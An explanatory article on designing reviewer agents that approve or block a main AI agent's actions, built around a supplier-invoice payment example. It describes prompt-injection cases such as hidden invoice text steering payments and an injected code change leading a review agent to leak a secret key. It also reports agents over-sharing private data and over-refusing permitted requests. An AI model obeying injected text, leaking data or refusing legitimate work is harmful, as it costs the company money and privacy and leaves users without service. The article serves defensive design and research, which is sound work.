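# Reviewer agents and the access they need: data exposure, prompt injection and least-privilege checking

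## What a reviewer agent is and what it has to be given

A reviewer agent is a second AI model that checks the work of the main agent, which does the user's task by reading, writing and proposing actions. The reviewer judges those actions or outputs, usually just before they take effect, and allows or blocks them. To do this, it needs some of the main agent's access, and the safety of the arrangement depends largely on how much access it has.

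An AI agent is a language model with tools. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes how developers run such a model in a loop. The program around the model reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for, such as one that fetches an email or looks up an order, adds the result to the same running document and has the model continue. The user's request and a stranger's email end up in the same text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

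### Why add a second model

Ordinary code can check a good deal of what an agent proposes by enforcing fixed rules, called policy checks. A policy check can refuse any payment above a limit or to an unknown account, but it is much worse at determining whether a permitted action is part of the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to make. An employee would probably notice this and ask someone.

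People can judge such cases, but not every few minutes all day. Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, Claude Code, which the programmer Simon Willison discussed in August 2026 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves requests, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

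That is a big gap, and a good reason to prefer a reviewer to a person clicking OK. But those commands were obviously dangerous, and the study did not test whether an attacker could persuade the reviewer to approve a harmful action. A separate evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, came closer to testing this. None of its 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, though this result covers the models and their reviewer together. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant human approval but still wants more independent confirmation. He worries about an instruction that looks like routine software set-up but brings in a malicious package.

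Developers place the second model at different points. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies pre-action review, which judges a fully specified message or tool call just before the agent sends or runs it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a layered design in which a fast filter screens everything the agent's tools return and passes only what it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. Pre-action review is easier to picture and suits payments.

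### A running example: supplier invoices

Suppose a company's suppliers send invoices by email. The main agent opens each message, reads the attached invoice, finds the matching purchase order and proposes paying a specific amount to a specific bank account for that order. The reviewer agent approves or blocks the payment. If it approves, ordinary code sends the payment to the bank.

| Item | Who can write it | What makes it sensitive |
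|---|---|---|
| Email and attached invoice | Anyone who has the address | Prices, the supplier's bank details |
| Older mail in the same inbox | Anyone who has the address | Contracts, disputes, other suppliers' terms |
| Purchase order | Purchasing staff | Negotiated prices |
| Vendor record, with the bank account on file | Finance staff | Bank details of every supplier |
| Payment history | The payment system | Cash position, trading partners |
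| Main agent's proposal and its stated reasons | The main agent, after reading the invoice | Whatever it copied from the rows above |

The proposal in the last row counts as attacker-written text. A supplier cannot type into it but can influence it, because the main agent writes it after reading the invoice. The term therefore has to cover any content an outsider can influence.

Two tools move money. The payment tool does so directly. The tool that edits the bank account on file does so later, when the company pays the next legitimate invoice into the new account. Only finance staff in this company have access to this editing tool. The main agent also has a tool for replying to suppliers, which sends text outside the company.

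### View and authority

The reviewer may receive data (the invoice, the order, the vendor record), tools (a search over past payments, for example) and the main agent's outputs (the proposal, perhaps with its reasons). Its view is everything it reads or can look up when it decides. Its authority is everything it can cause through its verdict, tools and credentials.

Designers are likely to underrate authority, because a reviewer with no tools looks harmless. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, separates permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does and sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read it. Similarly, the invoice reviewer has no permission to call the bank,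 but it has the authority to cause a payment, because the payment code calls the bank when the reviewer answers "approve".

What a reviewer can see and what it can do can vary separately. One reviewer might read the whole inbox but only write a note for a clerk, while another might see just four fields but be able to release any sum the company owes. A tool can expand either or both. Searching past payments lets the reviewer see more. Opening a web address to check a supplier's site does too, but it also sends a request to someone else's server, and the address can carry data with it.

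### Three ideas from computer security

Prompt injection is attacker-written text that a model follows as an instruction. In the running example, an invoice contains text that leads the main agent to propose paying the wrong account. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text, because a document can contain content that is passed to the model but not shown on screen.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for and who sent it, as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a finished report to some address. That request is content to report if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The same request may also be fine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger.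 Invoices are hard to judge because they are requests to send money somewhere. A notice of new bank details may be routine business or attempted theft, and the words can be identical. A reviewer that sees only the words cannot tell which it is, and this is one reason reviewers end up with so much access.

The principle of least privilege is much older. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed that every program and user should run with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The invoice reviewer should therefore have access to the vendor record for the supplier on the invoice, but not to other suppliers' records. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* applies the principle to agents that review code, which should not need a tool that runs commands, and gives an example of the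 risk. An outsider hides instructions in a proposed code change. The reviewing agent reads the change, uses its command tool to fetch a secret key and posts the key in its public review comment.

Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. A reviewer with no permissions meets the standard of least permission even if its approval can allow an account to be emptied, so least authority is the useful standard for reviewers.

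Saltzer and Schroeder's list also contains the best argument for having a reviewer, which they call separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys and no single deception is then enough to open it. For a reviewer, the benefit depends on its check being independent of the main agent's. If both agents read the same invoice and the same hidden text misleads them, a single deception gets past both checks.

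*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes its name from a problem with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler could write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler held authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to keep the two apart. In the running example, a supplier cannot call the payment tool, but can use the company's authority to pay by sending an invoice that steers the main agent.

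Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra right. In the same way, a reviewer that is safe while it only advises can become dangerous when someone connects its verdict to the bank, even if the reviewer itself doesn't change.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the model does not distinguish instructions from data and current defences only add that distinction on top. A reviewer built on a language model has the same weakness as the agent it checks.

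### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb help to spot a dangerous combination of access. The first, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, also reads untrusted content that an outsider may have written, and can send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the content that make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Willison has little faith in products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He recommends removing one of the three instead. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads the inbox and the vendor records, strangers write the invoices, and it can reply to suppliers.

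Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, through either human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The main agent again has all three, and the company could remove any one of them. It could accept invoices only from senders it trusts, though a thief may have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could run the agent in a test environment that makes no real payments. Or it could let the agent only propose payments and leave the decision to a person or another system, such as the reviewer.

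Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule, partly because his own trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram marking the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that do not matter, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

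Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent. Anything that can release real money has [B], however little it can read. But Willison was right about how people will use the rule. A designer who takes [B] to mean private data might hide the inbox history and the vendor records from the main agent and conclude that it has only two of the properties. The next dishonest invoice could still get the wrong account paid.

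Both tests also apply to the reviewer. Suppose it reads the invoice and the vendor record and answers only "approve" or "block". It appears to pass the trifecta test, because it has private data and untrusted content but no channel to the outside. (It would have one if it also wrote a reason for each refusal and the main agent forwarded that reason to the supplier.) It fails the Rule of Two, because it reads an outsider's text, controls a sensitive system and can change the company's bank balance by approving an invoice. Meta's rule would therefore require someone to supervise the reviewer, even though the company installed it to supervise the main agent.

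Neither Meta nor OpenAI relies on a reviewer to escape that loop. In 2025 Meta listed "oversight agents" as a research direction and preferred conventional guardrails and human approval for the time being. OpenAI's 2026 guide is a little more positive about "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate and authorise access, but it treats review models as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

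A reviewer of real payments cannot give up [B], so a designer can only remove [A] or [C]. Removing [C] means that the reviewer's verdict cannot release money unless a policy check or a person also agrees. Removing [A] means keeping outsiders' text away from the reviewer, which is hard because even a bare proposal holds an amount and an account number that the main agent may have copied from the invoice.

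Every reviewer agent creates three security problems. The first is exposure, because sensitive data reaches another model, more logs and perhaps another company. The second is that outsiders can steer the reviewer with text they put in the content it has to check. The third is that an attacker who compromises the reviewer can see everything it sees and use its permissions.

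## Stating what the reviewer must decide and the least evidence that settles it

"Check the agent" is a poor instruction for a reviewer because anything might be relevant. A designer who starts there will probably show the reviewer everything, to be safe. It is much better to ask "Is this payment going to the bank account on file for the supplier on the purchase order?" because the reviewer can answer yes or no from two records.

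A usable question names one proposed action or output and one standard to judge it by. Writing the standard down seems to help the model as well as the designer. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on business requests that company records made permissible in one version and forbidden in another. On 12 tasks where the agent had to confirm some condition before opening a protected record, four models handled both versions correctly between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time without help. A checklist of about sixty words, which named the conditions to confirm but none of the answers, raised all four to at least 97.2%. The test was small, and only the weakest model's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models were also doing the tasks themselves, not reviewing someone else's work. But a checklist takes little effort to add, and the designer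 has to work out the conditions anyway to decide what access to grant.

Zhao and Lin distinguish evidence that justifies going ahead, evidence that establishes a prohibition, and evidence too thin to do either. The designer should decide beforehand what happens when the evidence is too thin. For a payment, the sensible choice is to hold it for a clerk.

### What four common questions need

| Question | Least evidence that settles it | Must the reviewer see outsiders' text? |
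|---|---|---|
| Did the user authorise this action? | The user's request, the exact action, the user's permissions, and a trusted fact for each detail the request leaves open | Often not |
| Does this output contain a secret? | The output, its recipient, and a way to compare it with known secrets | Only what the output repeats |
| Does this summary match its source? | The summary and the source | Yes |
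| Is this code safe to merge? | The change, the code around it and the settings it runs under | Yes, if an outsider wrote the change |

*PROVISO* (2026) breaks the question of whether an action is authorised into smaller tests. The user's initial request is the only source of authority. Untrusted content may supply data that the request needs, but it may not add an action or broaden one. A checker tests whether the action's whole effect, including recipients and quantities, falls within the request, and whether the action would still be justified without any instructions from untrusted text. For example, if a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay invoices that match open orders, an invoice can supply the amount, because the task needs one, but it cannot add a second payment.

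Requests also leave out claims that the action depends on, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) starts from these claims. Cancelling "my reservation", for instance, assumes that there is only one. The agent may act if, for each claim, it has seen that the claim is true, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. A supplier payment depends on the order being open and unpaid, the amount fitting the order, and the account belonging to the supplier. The company's own records cover all of these, so the reviewer doesn't need the text of the invoice.

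That is a short list compared with what authorisation can depend on in principle. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's prompt, everything the agent has done so far, its memory, the state of the systems around it, the sources it has authenticated and the permissions between them. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that access to much less than the whole record can help a lot. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which one field changes and the right answer changes with it. Ten models got both scenarios in a pair right 5.8% of the time when they could not see that field, and 49% of the time when they had a list of what the user may do and a label showing who wrote each document.

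Still, 49% is not good. Even with both pieces of information, the models failed 37% of the requests they should have carried out, often because the material looked sensitive. Giving a model enough evidence to settle a question does not guarantee that it will use that evidence properly. The tests date from April and May 2026, and newer models may do better.

*SudoBench* also shows why the table has "often not" instead of "no". Ordinary code can look up the answer if it depends on what the user may do, but if it depends on which document prompted the action, someone has to track where each instruction came from, because no permission list contains that information.

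The reviewer should also rely on records over the main agent's account of what it did. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), the judge model relies first on saved files and server logs, and uses the agent's closing message only as support. The invoice reviewer should likewise read the payment call itself rather than the main agent's description of it.

A reviewer checking for leaked secrets can recognise a payment card number from the output alone, but it cannot tell whether a string of forty random characters is a live password or a harmless file identifier. Ordinary code can compare the string with the company's store of credentials and return "match" or "no match", so the reviewer never sees the store. This comparison will miss a password that the main agent has encoded or split up, and it is little use for secrets without a fixed form, such as a negotiated price.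 For those, the recipient matters most, because the company can send a supplier that supplier's own prices but not a rival's.

When a reviewer must decide whether a summary is accurate, no trusted fact can replace the source. A reviewer that sees only the summary "The supplier accepts the new terms" cannot tell whether the supplier's letter says that. The main agent could attach a supporting passage to each claim, and code could confirm that the passages occur in the source. The reviewer could then check the claims against a few paragraphs, but it would not catch omissions. If the supplier's acceptance depends on a condition in paragraph nine, some component has to read that paragraph, though it need not be the one that makes the decision.

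*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 300 code functions that popular research datasets labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 were, and the researchers could not confirm any of those from the function's own code alone. One function, for example, crashes if a caller asks it to split data into zero parts, so whether that matters depends on whether any caller can pass it a zero. In most cases the missing evidence was either the code of another function or the values that callers pass in. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them they could construct a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

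These were single functions, mostly in C. A reviewer of code changes normally sees more than one function, but still only part of the code. The designer can let it read the surrounding code or give it an easier question. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes the second approach and reports the condition under which a function would be unsafe. A reviewer that sees only the function can support a finding such as "unsafe if a caller can pass zero", and someone with access to the callers can then check whether any of them can.

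### When two cases look the same

If two payments need different verdicts but look identical to the reviewer, a reviewer that always gives the same answer to the same input will get at least one of them wrong. If it answers at random, the chance of each verdict is still the same for both payments.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves this. Let p be the probability that an agent acts on what it sees. It wrongly acts in the attack case with probability p and wrongly refuses in the legitimate case with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities add up to 1 however capable the agent is, so a stricter reviewer only shifts errors from the attack case to the legitimate one. The theorem does not show that every system faces such a pair of cases, since that depends on what the attacker controls and what the agent can verify.

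*DeputyBench* uses the same logic to stop models from passing a task by its wording alone. In 130 of its tasks, the two versions start with identical text. A fixed rule that reads only this text never gets both versions right, and a rule that guesses gets both right at most a quarter of the time.

With many cases, the designer can calculate the lowest error that any reviewer could reach. Sort the cases into groups that look identical in the view, and call each group v. Then:

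lowest possible error = Σᵥ min { P(v and should approve), P(v and should block) }

P is the share of all cases, and the sum runs over the groups. Approving a whole group gets its bad cases wrong, and blocking it gets its good cases wrong, so the best choice for each group is the one that gets fewer cases wrong. Statisticians call the total the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) write it equivalently as an average over cases in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*

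Suppose a reviewer must approve or block each of twenty supplier payments, and someone has altered the bank account in two of them. The reviewer sees a supplier name, an order number and a plausible amount for each payment, but nothing that distinguishes the two altered payments from the eighteen correct ones. Approving all twenty gives 2 errors and blocking all twenty gives 18, so no reviewer with this view can expect an error rate below 2/20, or 10%.

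The view could also include one trusted fact: whether the account matches the supplier register, which is the set of vendor records that finance staff maintain. The eighteen good payments match and the two bad ones don't, so each group would contain only one kind of case and both minimums would be zero. A reviewer could then judge all twenty payments correctly without seeing any invoice text.

The formula counts every error equally, but paying a thief usually costs far more than delaying a supplier. In the original group of twenty, blocking everything becomes the cheaper policy once a false approval costs more than nine times as much as a false block. The formula also treats the shares as fixed, but an attacker who learns that the reviewer approves this kind of payment will send more.

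The groups also have to cover cases that could arise, not just the twenty at hand. If the reviewer saw invoice numbers, every payment would look unique and the calculated error would drop to zero, even though an invoice number doesn't show who owns an account. Something similar happens in real tests. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only word counts, and on one dataset it scored 0.86 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.96 for the best published system. A good score on past cases therefore doesn't prove that the view contains the deciding evidence.

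### How much access verification needs

In the invoice example, something has to check the bank account against the register, but ordinary code can do that. It compares two numbers, cannot follow instructions, and passes on only a yes or no. People often argue for giving the reviewer broad access because it cannot verify what it cannot see, but that does not justify access to the rest of the inbox. A reviewer could read all twenty invoices in full and still not know which accounts were genuine, because a thief can copy a real invoice and change one line.

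The comparison has to use the supplier named on the purchase order, though. If the code takes the name from the invoice, a dishonest supplier on the register can claim payment for someone else's order, and its own account will match.

*DeputyBench* found that agents read both too much and too little. On forbidden requests, 78.3% of violations were premature reads of protected records. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did this in about a third of the forbidden cases and then correctly refused the action every time, so testing only its final decisions would have missed the problem. Other models stopped too early, and two thirds of the failures on permitted requests came from agents that never opened the deciding record. Telling agents to investigate thoroughly would lead to more premature reads, while a general ban on reading would make them miss the deciding record more often. It is better to identify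 that record and supply the relevant fact from it. When Zhao and Lin did roughly this, by putting the policy and the deciding records in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed about half as many tool calls on forbidden requests as it did with the checklist, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

When a fact separates the cases perfectly, a policy check can settle the question without a model. The reviewer is left with questions that fixed rules handle badly, some of which can never be reduced to a list of facts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker can keep inventing new stories, while each way of verifying claims covers only some of them.

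Deployed reviewers already operate with some of this loss. Google's reviewer for Chrome sees only metadata about the proposed action, and Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic also lets organisations list the code repositories, storage buckets and domains they trust, which gives the reviewer information it could not get from those messages and calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the reviewer may still allow a risky action when it knows too little about the user's systems.

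### When the trusted source is wrong

A trusted fact comes from a source that the attacker cannot write to, so it is hard to forge, but it can still be false. The register may be out of date because a supplier recently changed banks. Or an attacker may have persuaded someone in finance to change the account on file, and so written to the source indirectly.

Suppose that three of the eighteen good payments among the twenty don't match the register because the suppliers really have changed banks, and that one of the two bad payments does match because the thief has already got the register changed. The matching group then has 15 good payments and 1 bad one, and the other group has 3 good and 1 bad. The lowest possible number of errors is 1 + 1 = 2, the same as without the fact.

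The fact still has some value, because some errors do more harm than others. Holding the four mismatches stops one theft but causes three delays, which is worthwhile if a theft does more than three times as much harm as a delay. But the other theft shows up as a "match", which reassures the reviewer, and it goes through.

The benchmarks offer little guidance here. *DeputyBench* treats company records as trustworthy, and *SudoBench* assumes that the attacker cannot change the labels or the permission lists. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a system that uses fixed rules to decide whether an agent may act, treats the freshness of evidence as part of the problem and sends unresolved cases to people. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires evidence for each field of an action but warns that the checks may still be incomplete.

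A designer can have the code report whether the account matches the register, when the account last changed, and whether a second employee confirmed the change. "Matches, changed four days ago, unconfirmed" should get a different verdict from "matches, unchanged since 2021". The extra facts help the reviewer tell these cases apart without exposing more of the invoice. If the register and the proposal disagree, reading the invoice will not settle which is right, because whoever is seeking the payment may have written it. A clerk can instead phone the supplier on the number the company already had.

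## Counting and reducing the data copied to the reviewer

Sending an invoice to a reviewer usually creates several copies of it. The company that runs the model may log the request, a debugging tool may save it again, and the reviewer's written reason may quote part of it. After choosing the evidence a reviewer needs, a designer therefore has to find out where that evidence ends up.

### Making an exposure inventory

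An exposure inventory is a list of those copies. To make one:

1. List every field the reviewer receives, including fields that arrive inside something else, such as a phone number in an email signature.
2. Send one test request through the system and write down every place that stores any of it.
3. For each place, write down who can read the copy, including staff at outside companies.
4. Write down how long the copy lasts and what deletes it.
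5. Remove any field that never changes a verdict, and switch off any copy that nobody uses.

People miss things in step 2. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an agent can expose data through the queries it writes, the results it gets back, the details it passes to tools, its memory, its messages to other agents and its final answer. If the invoice reviewer can search past payments, both the searches and the results belong in the inventory.

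Suppose the company handles 5,000 invoices a year. Each has 12 fields: supplier, contact person, email address, phone number, tax number, invoice number, order number, invoice date, due date, line items, amount and bank account. The inventory for the reviewer might look like this:

| Place | What it stores | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's misuse logs | The request and the verdict | Authorised provider staff | 30 days |
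| Model provider's stored responses | The request and the verdict | The company's developers | 30 days, unless they turn storage off |
| The company's prompt log | The request and the verdict | The company's engineers | One year |
| Outside vendor's tracing tool, which records each step for debugging | The request, the verdict and every tool call | Engineers, the vendor's support staff | Until someone deletes it |
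| Verdict saved with the payment | The verdict, the reason and anything the reason quotes | Finance staff, auditors | Seven years |

The first two periods follow OpenAI's rules, and the last three are invented. By default, OpenAI keeps misuse logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses service, one way for developers to call its models, separately stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this storage off. A developer who knows about only one of these copies may wrongly think the data has been deleted.

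The saved verdict is the smallest copy, but the company keeps it for seven years. If the reviewer explains a refusal by quoting the invoice, the quotation will remain long after the provider's copies and the prompt log are gone. Using a short reason code instead keeps the invoice text out of the saved verdict.

### What the extra copies add to the risk

If the reviewer receives all 12 fields, every place that stores its requests collects 60,000 values a year. The payment decision needs only the supplier, order number, amount and bank account, and sending just those four cuts the total to 20,000. Code could also check the account number against the supplier register and send the reviewer only the result. Counting values is a crude measure because it treats a due date and a bank account as equally sensitive.

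The risk of a breach also grows with the number of organisations holding the data. Before the company adds a reviewer, only the company and the main agent's model provider hold it. Adding a reviewer from a second provider and an outside tracing tool brings the total to four. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach rises from 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.94%.

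The breaches are probably not independent, since two of the vendors may rent servers from the same cloud company or use the same flawed software, and one stolen password may open accounts at several of them. But this hardly affects the conclusion. With four holders at 1% each, the chance of at least one breach must be between 1% and 4%, however closely the breaches are linked. When breaches are linked, they happen less often but expose more holders each time. The assumption that every holder has a 1% chance of a breach is weaker, since a small start-up and a large cloud provider are unlikely to be equally secure.

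The average number of values exposed is more useful for comparing designs, because averages can be added whether or not the breaches are independent. If the two new holders each keep a year of full requests, the average is 2 × 1% × 60,000 = 1,200 values a year. Sending only four fields reduces it to 400. If the holders also delete requests after 30 days, each has about 411 invoices at any moment, and the average falls to about 33. In this example, short retention reduces the average more than sending fewer fields does, though a thief who stays inside a system for months will collect more than one month's data.

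### What agents pass to each other

When an agent, rather than the designer, decides what to tell another agent, it tends to include far more than the other needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the median scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields, and the task required three. The five models tested were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model did each task once as a single agent and once as two agents, with a coordinator delegating work to the other. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

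They counted a leak whenever a sensitive field the task didn't require appeared in a channel, even if only another agent in the same system could read it. Their software can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. The full experiment covered three of them.

| Where a run leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
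|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | No such channel | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | No such channel | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final outputs leaked less, but the system as a whole leaked more. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or the memory leaked data while the output did not, so someone who audited only the outputs would have missed those leaks.

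The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-agent systems, because single agents also write logs and call tools, and the 43.2% figure doesn't include those. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and the logs leaked even more often.

Attacks had little to do with the leakage, most of which seems to be ordinary over-sharing. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one and in 66.3% of the runs with the strongest kind. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked only 28% to 35% of the time. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the absence of attacks, but their own breakdown does not support that explanation.

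These models all date from 2024, and messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. More importantly, the second agent was a worker, not a reviewer. A coordinator has to brief a worker in its own words, but ordinary code can assemble a reviewer's request from chosen fields. The rates therefore don't predict what a reviewer would receive, but they are a good reason not to let the main agent write the reviewer's briefing.

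Newer models still over-share. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 workplace scenarios without attackers. When a single agent held everyone's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared, at least once in three attempts, 40.3% of the facts it should have left out. When each user had a separate agent that started with only that user's data, the figure fell to 11.4%. But the separate agents gathered only 67.5% of the facts the task needed, compared with 98.7% for the single agent.

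How often a fact was passed on depended heavily on the kind of fact. As a single agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never passed on personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. An invoice agent would probably leave out a supplier's holiday plans, but it might well mention that the supplier changed banks because its director is getting divorced.

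### Using another model as a filter

A designer could have a separate model remove private information before the data reaches the agent that uses it. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several versions of this on meeting summaries in *1-2-3 Check*. In each meeting, people discuss some public matters and a secret about an absent colleague, who joins later. A good summary includes the public matters and omits the secret.

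In the three-agent version, an extractor lists what happened, a checker marks each item as private or public, and an executor writes the summary. In the two-agent version the extractor also does the marking. The researchers varied whether the executor received everything with the private items labelled, or only the public items. They also varied whether it could see the original transcript. The table shows how often summaries leaked the secret or omitted public information:

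| Version | GPT-4o leaks | GPT-4o omits | Llama 3.1 70B leaks | Llama 3.1 70B omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| Single agent, told to work through the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Two agents, labelled, transcript | 7.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Two agents, public only, transcript | 11.0% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Two agents, labelled, no transcript | 6.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 28.0% |
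| Two agents, public only, no transcript | 12.0% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 47.0% |
| Three agents, labelled, transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, public only, transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Three agents, labelled, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, public only, no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

No version is best for both models. A summary counts as bad here if it either leaked or omitted something. GPT-4o did best with three agents and labels but no transcript (17.5% bad, against 26.3% for the plain single agent). Llama did best with three agents, the transcript and only public items (20.5%, against 48.5%). Many of these figures have error margins of several points, so small differences between rows mean little.

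With GPT-4o, three agents and public items only, 15.0% of summaries leaked secrets, whether or not the executor had the transcript. Without the transcript, the executor could only repeat what the checker had sent, so the checker must have let those secrets through. Li and colleagues recommend using a strong model as the checker, which seems right.

The single agent that followed the same steps leaked very little, but it omitted public information in about three in ten summaries. Splitting the work between agents mainly helped the summaries keep more of that information. However, the filtering model still has to read everything it removes, which exposes the data to another model and means that model needs its own row in the inventory. Ordinary code can drop eight of an invoice's twelve fields without showing them to any model.

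### Ways to reduce exposure and what they cost

Sending the reviewer fewer fields doesn't make it less accurate if the missing fields never affect a verdict. But some fields do matter. For example, a reviewer that can't see an invoice's line items can't notice that the supplier has billed for goods nobody ordered. The designer can run old cases with and without each field and see which verdicts change. Old cases may not include the kind of fraud that a field would reveal, so someone who knows the business should also check the list of fields.

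**Redaction** keeps the document but masks the sensitive parts. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked unneeded fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut leakage inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because agents sometimes needed what the filter had hidden.

The values that filter had to hide were already identified. Finding sensitive values in ordinary text is harder, because people and models paraphrase. In the researchers' detection test, matching known markers and formats found only 18% of leaks, and adding a language model raised this to about 93%. Pattern matching therefore works for account numbers but would miss a phrase such as "they are having trouble paying their staff".

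Filters that use a model to judge what is private can remove too much. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes PrivacyChecker, which has a model list and judge each flow of information from one person to another before acting. When Gupta and colleagues tested it with a single agent, the agent passed on about 6% of the facts it should have left out, compared with 24.8% for unfiltered GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gathered only 77.9% of the facts it needed, down from 97.0%. A payment reviewer missing that much evidence would hold up many legitimate invoices.

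**Consistent pseudonyms** replace a name with the same stand-in every time, such as "Supplier 417". The reviewer can still notice that Supplier 417 has billed twice for one order, which it couldn't do if the name were blacked out. Code has to check whether a name is one letter away from a well-known company's before replacing it, because the reviewer won't see the original. Someone who knows the trade may still recognise a supplier from the amounts and dates. The list that links names to stand-ins is a new secret, and the company should keep it away from the reviewer and its logs.

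**Short retention** doesn't affect the verdict, because the copy is deleted after the reviewer has decided. But it makes it harder to investigate a bad payment later or test a new reviewer on old cases. The company can keep a small, protected set of cases for these purposes and have everyone else delete their copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers "zero data retention", which broadly means that the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after it replies. But according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this doesn't cover jobs that customers submit in batches, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days, so a company that switches to reviewing invoices overnight in batches loses the protection. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's hosted agents, whose transcripts stay until the customer deletes them. If Anthropic's systems flag a session for misuse, Anthropic may keep the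 content for up to two years. When a developer uses a schema to fix the format of a reviewer's answer, Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, so the schema shouldn't contain a list of supplier names.

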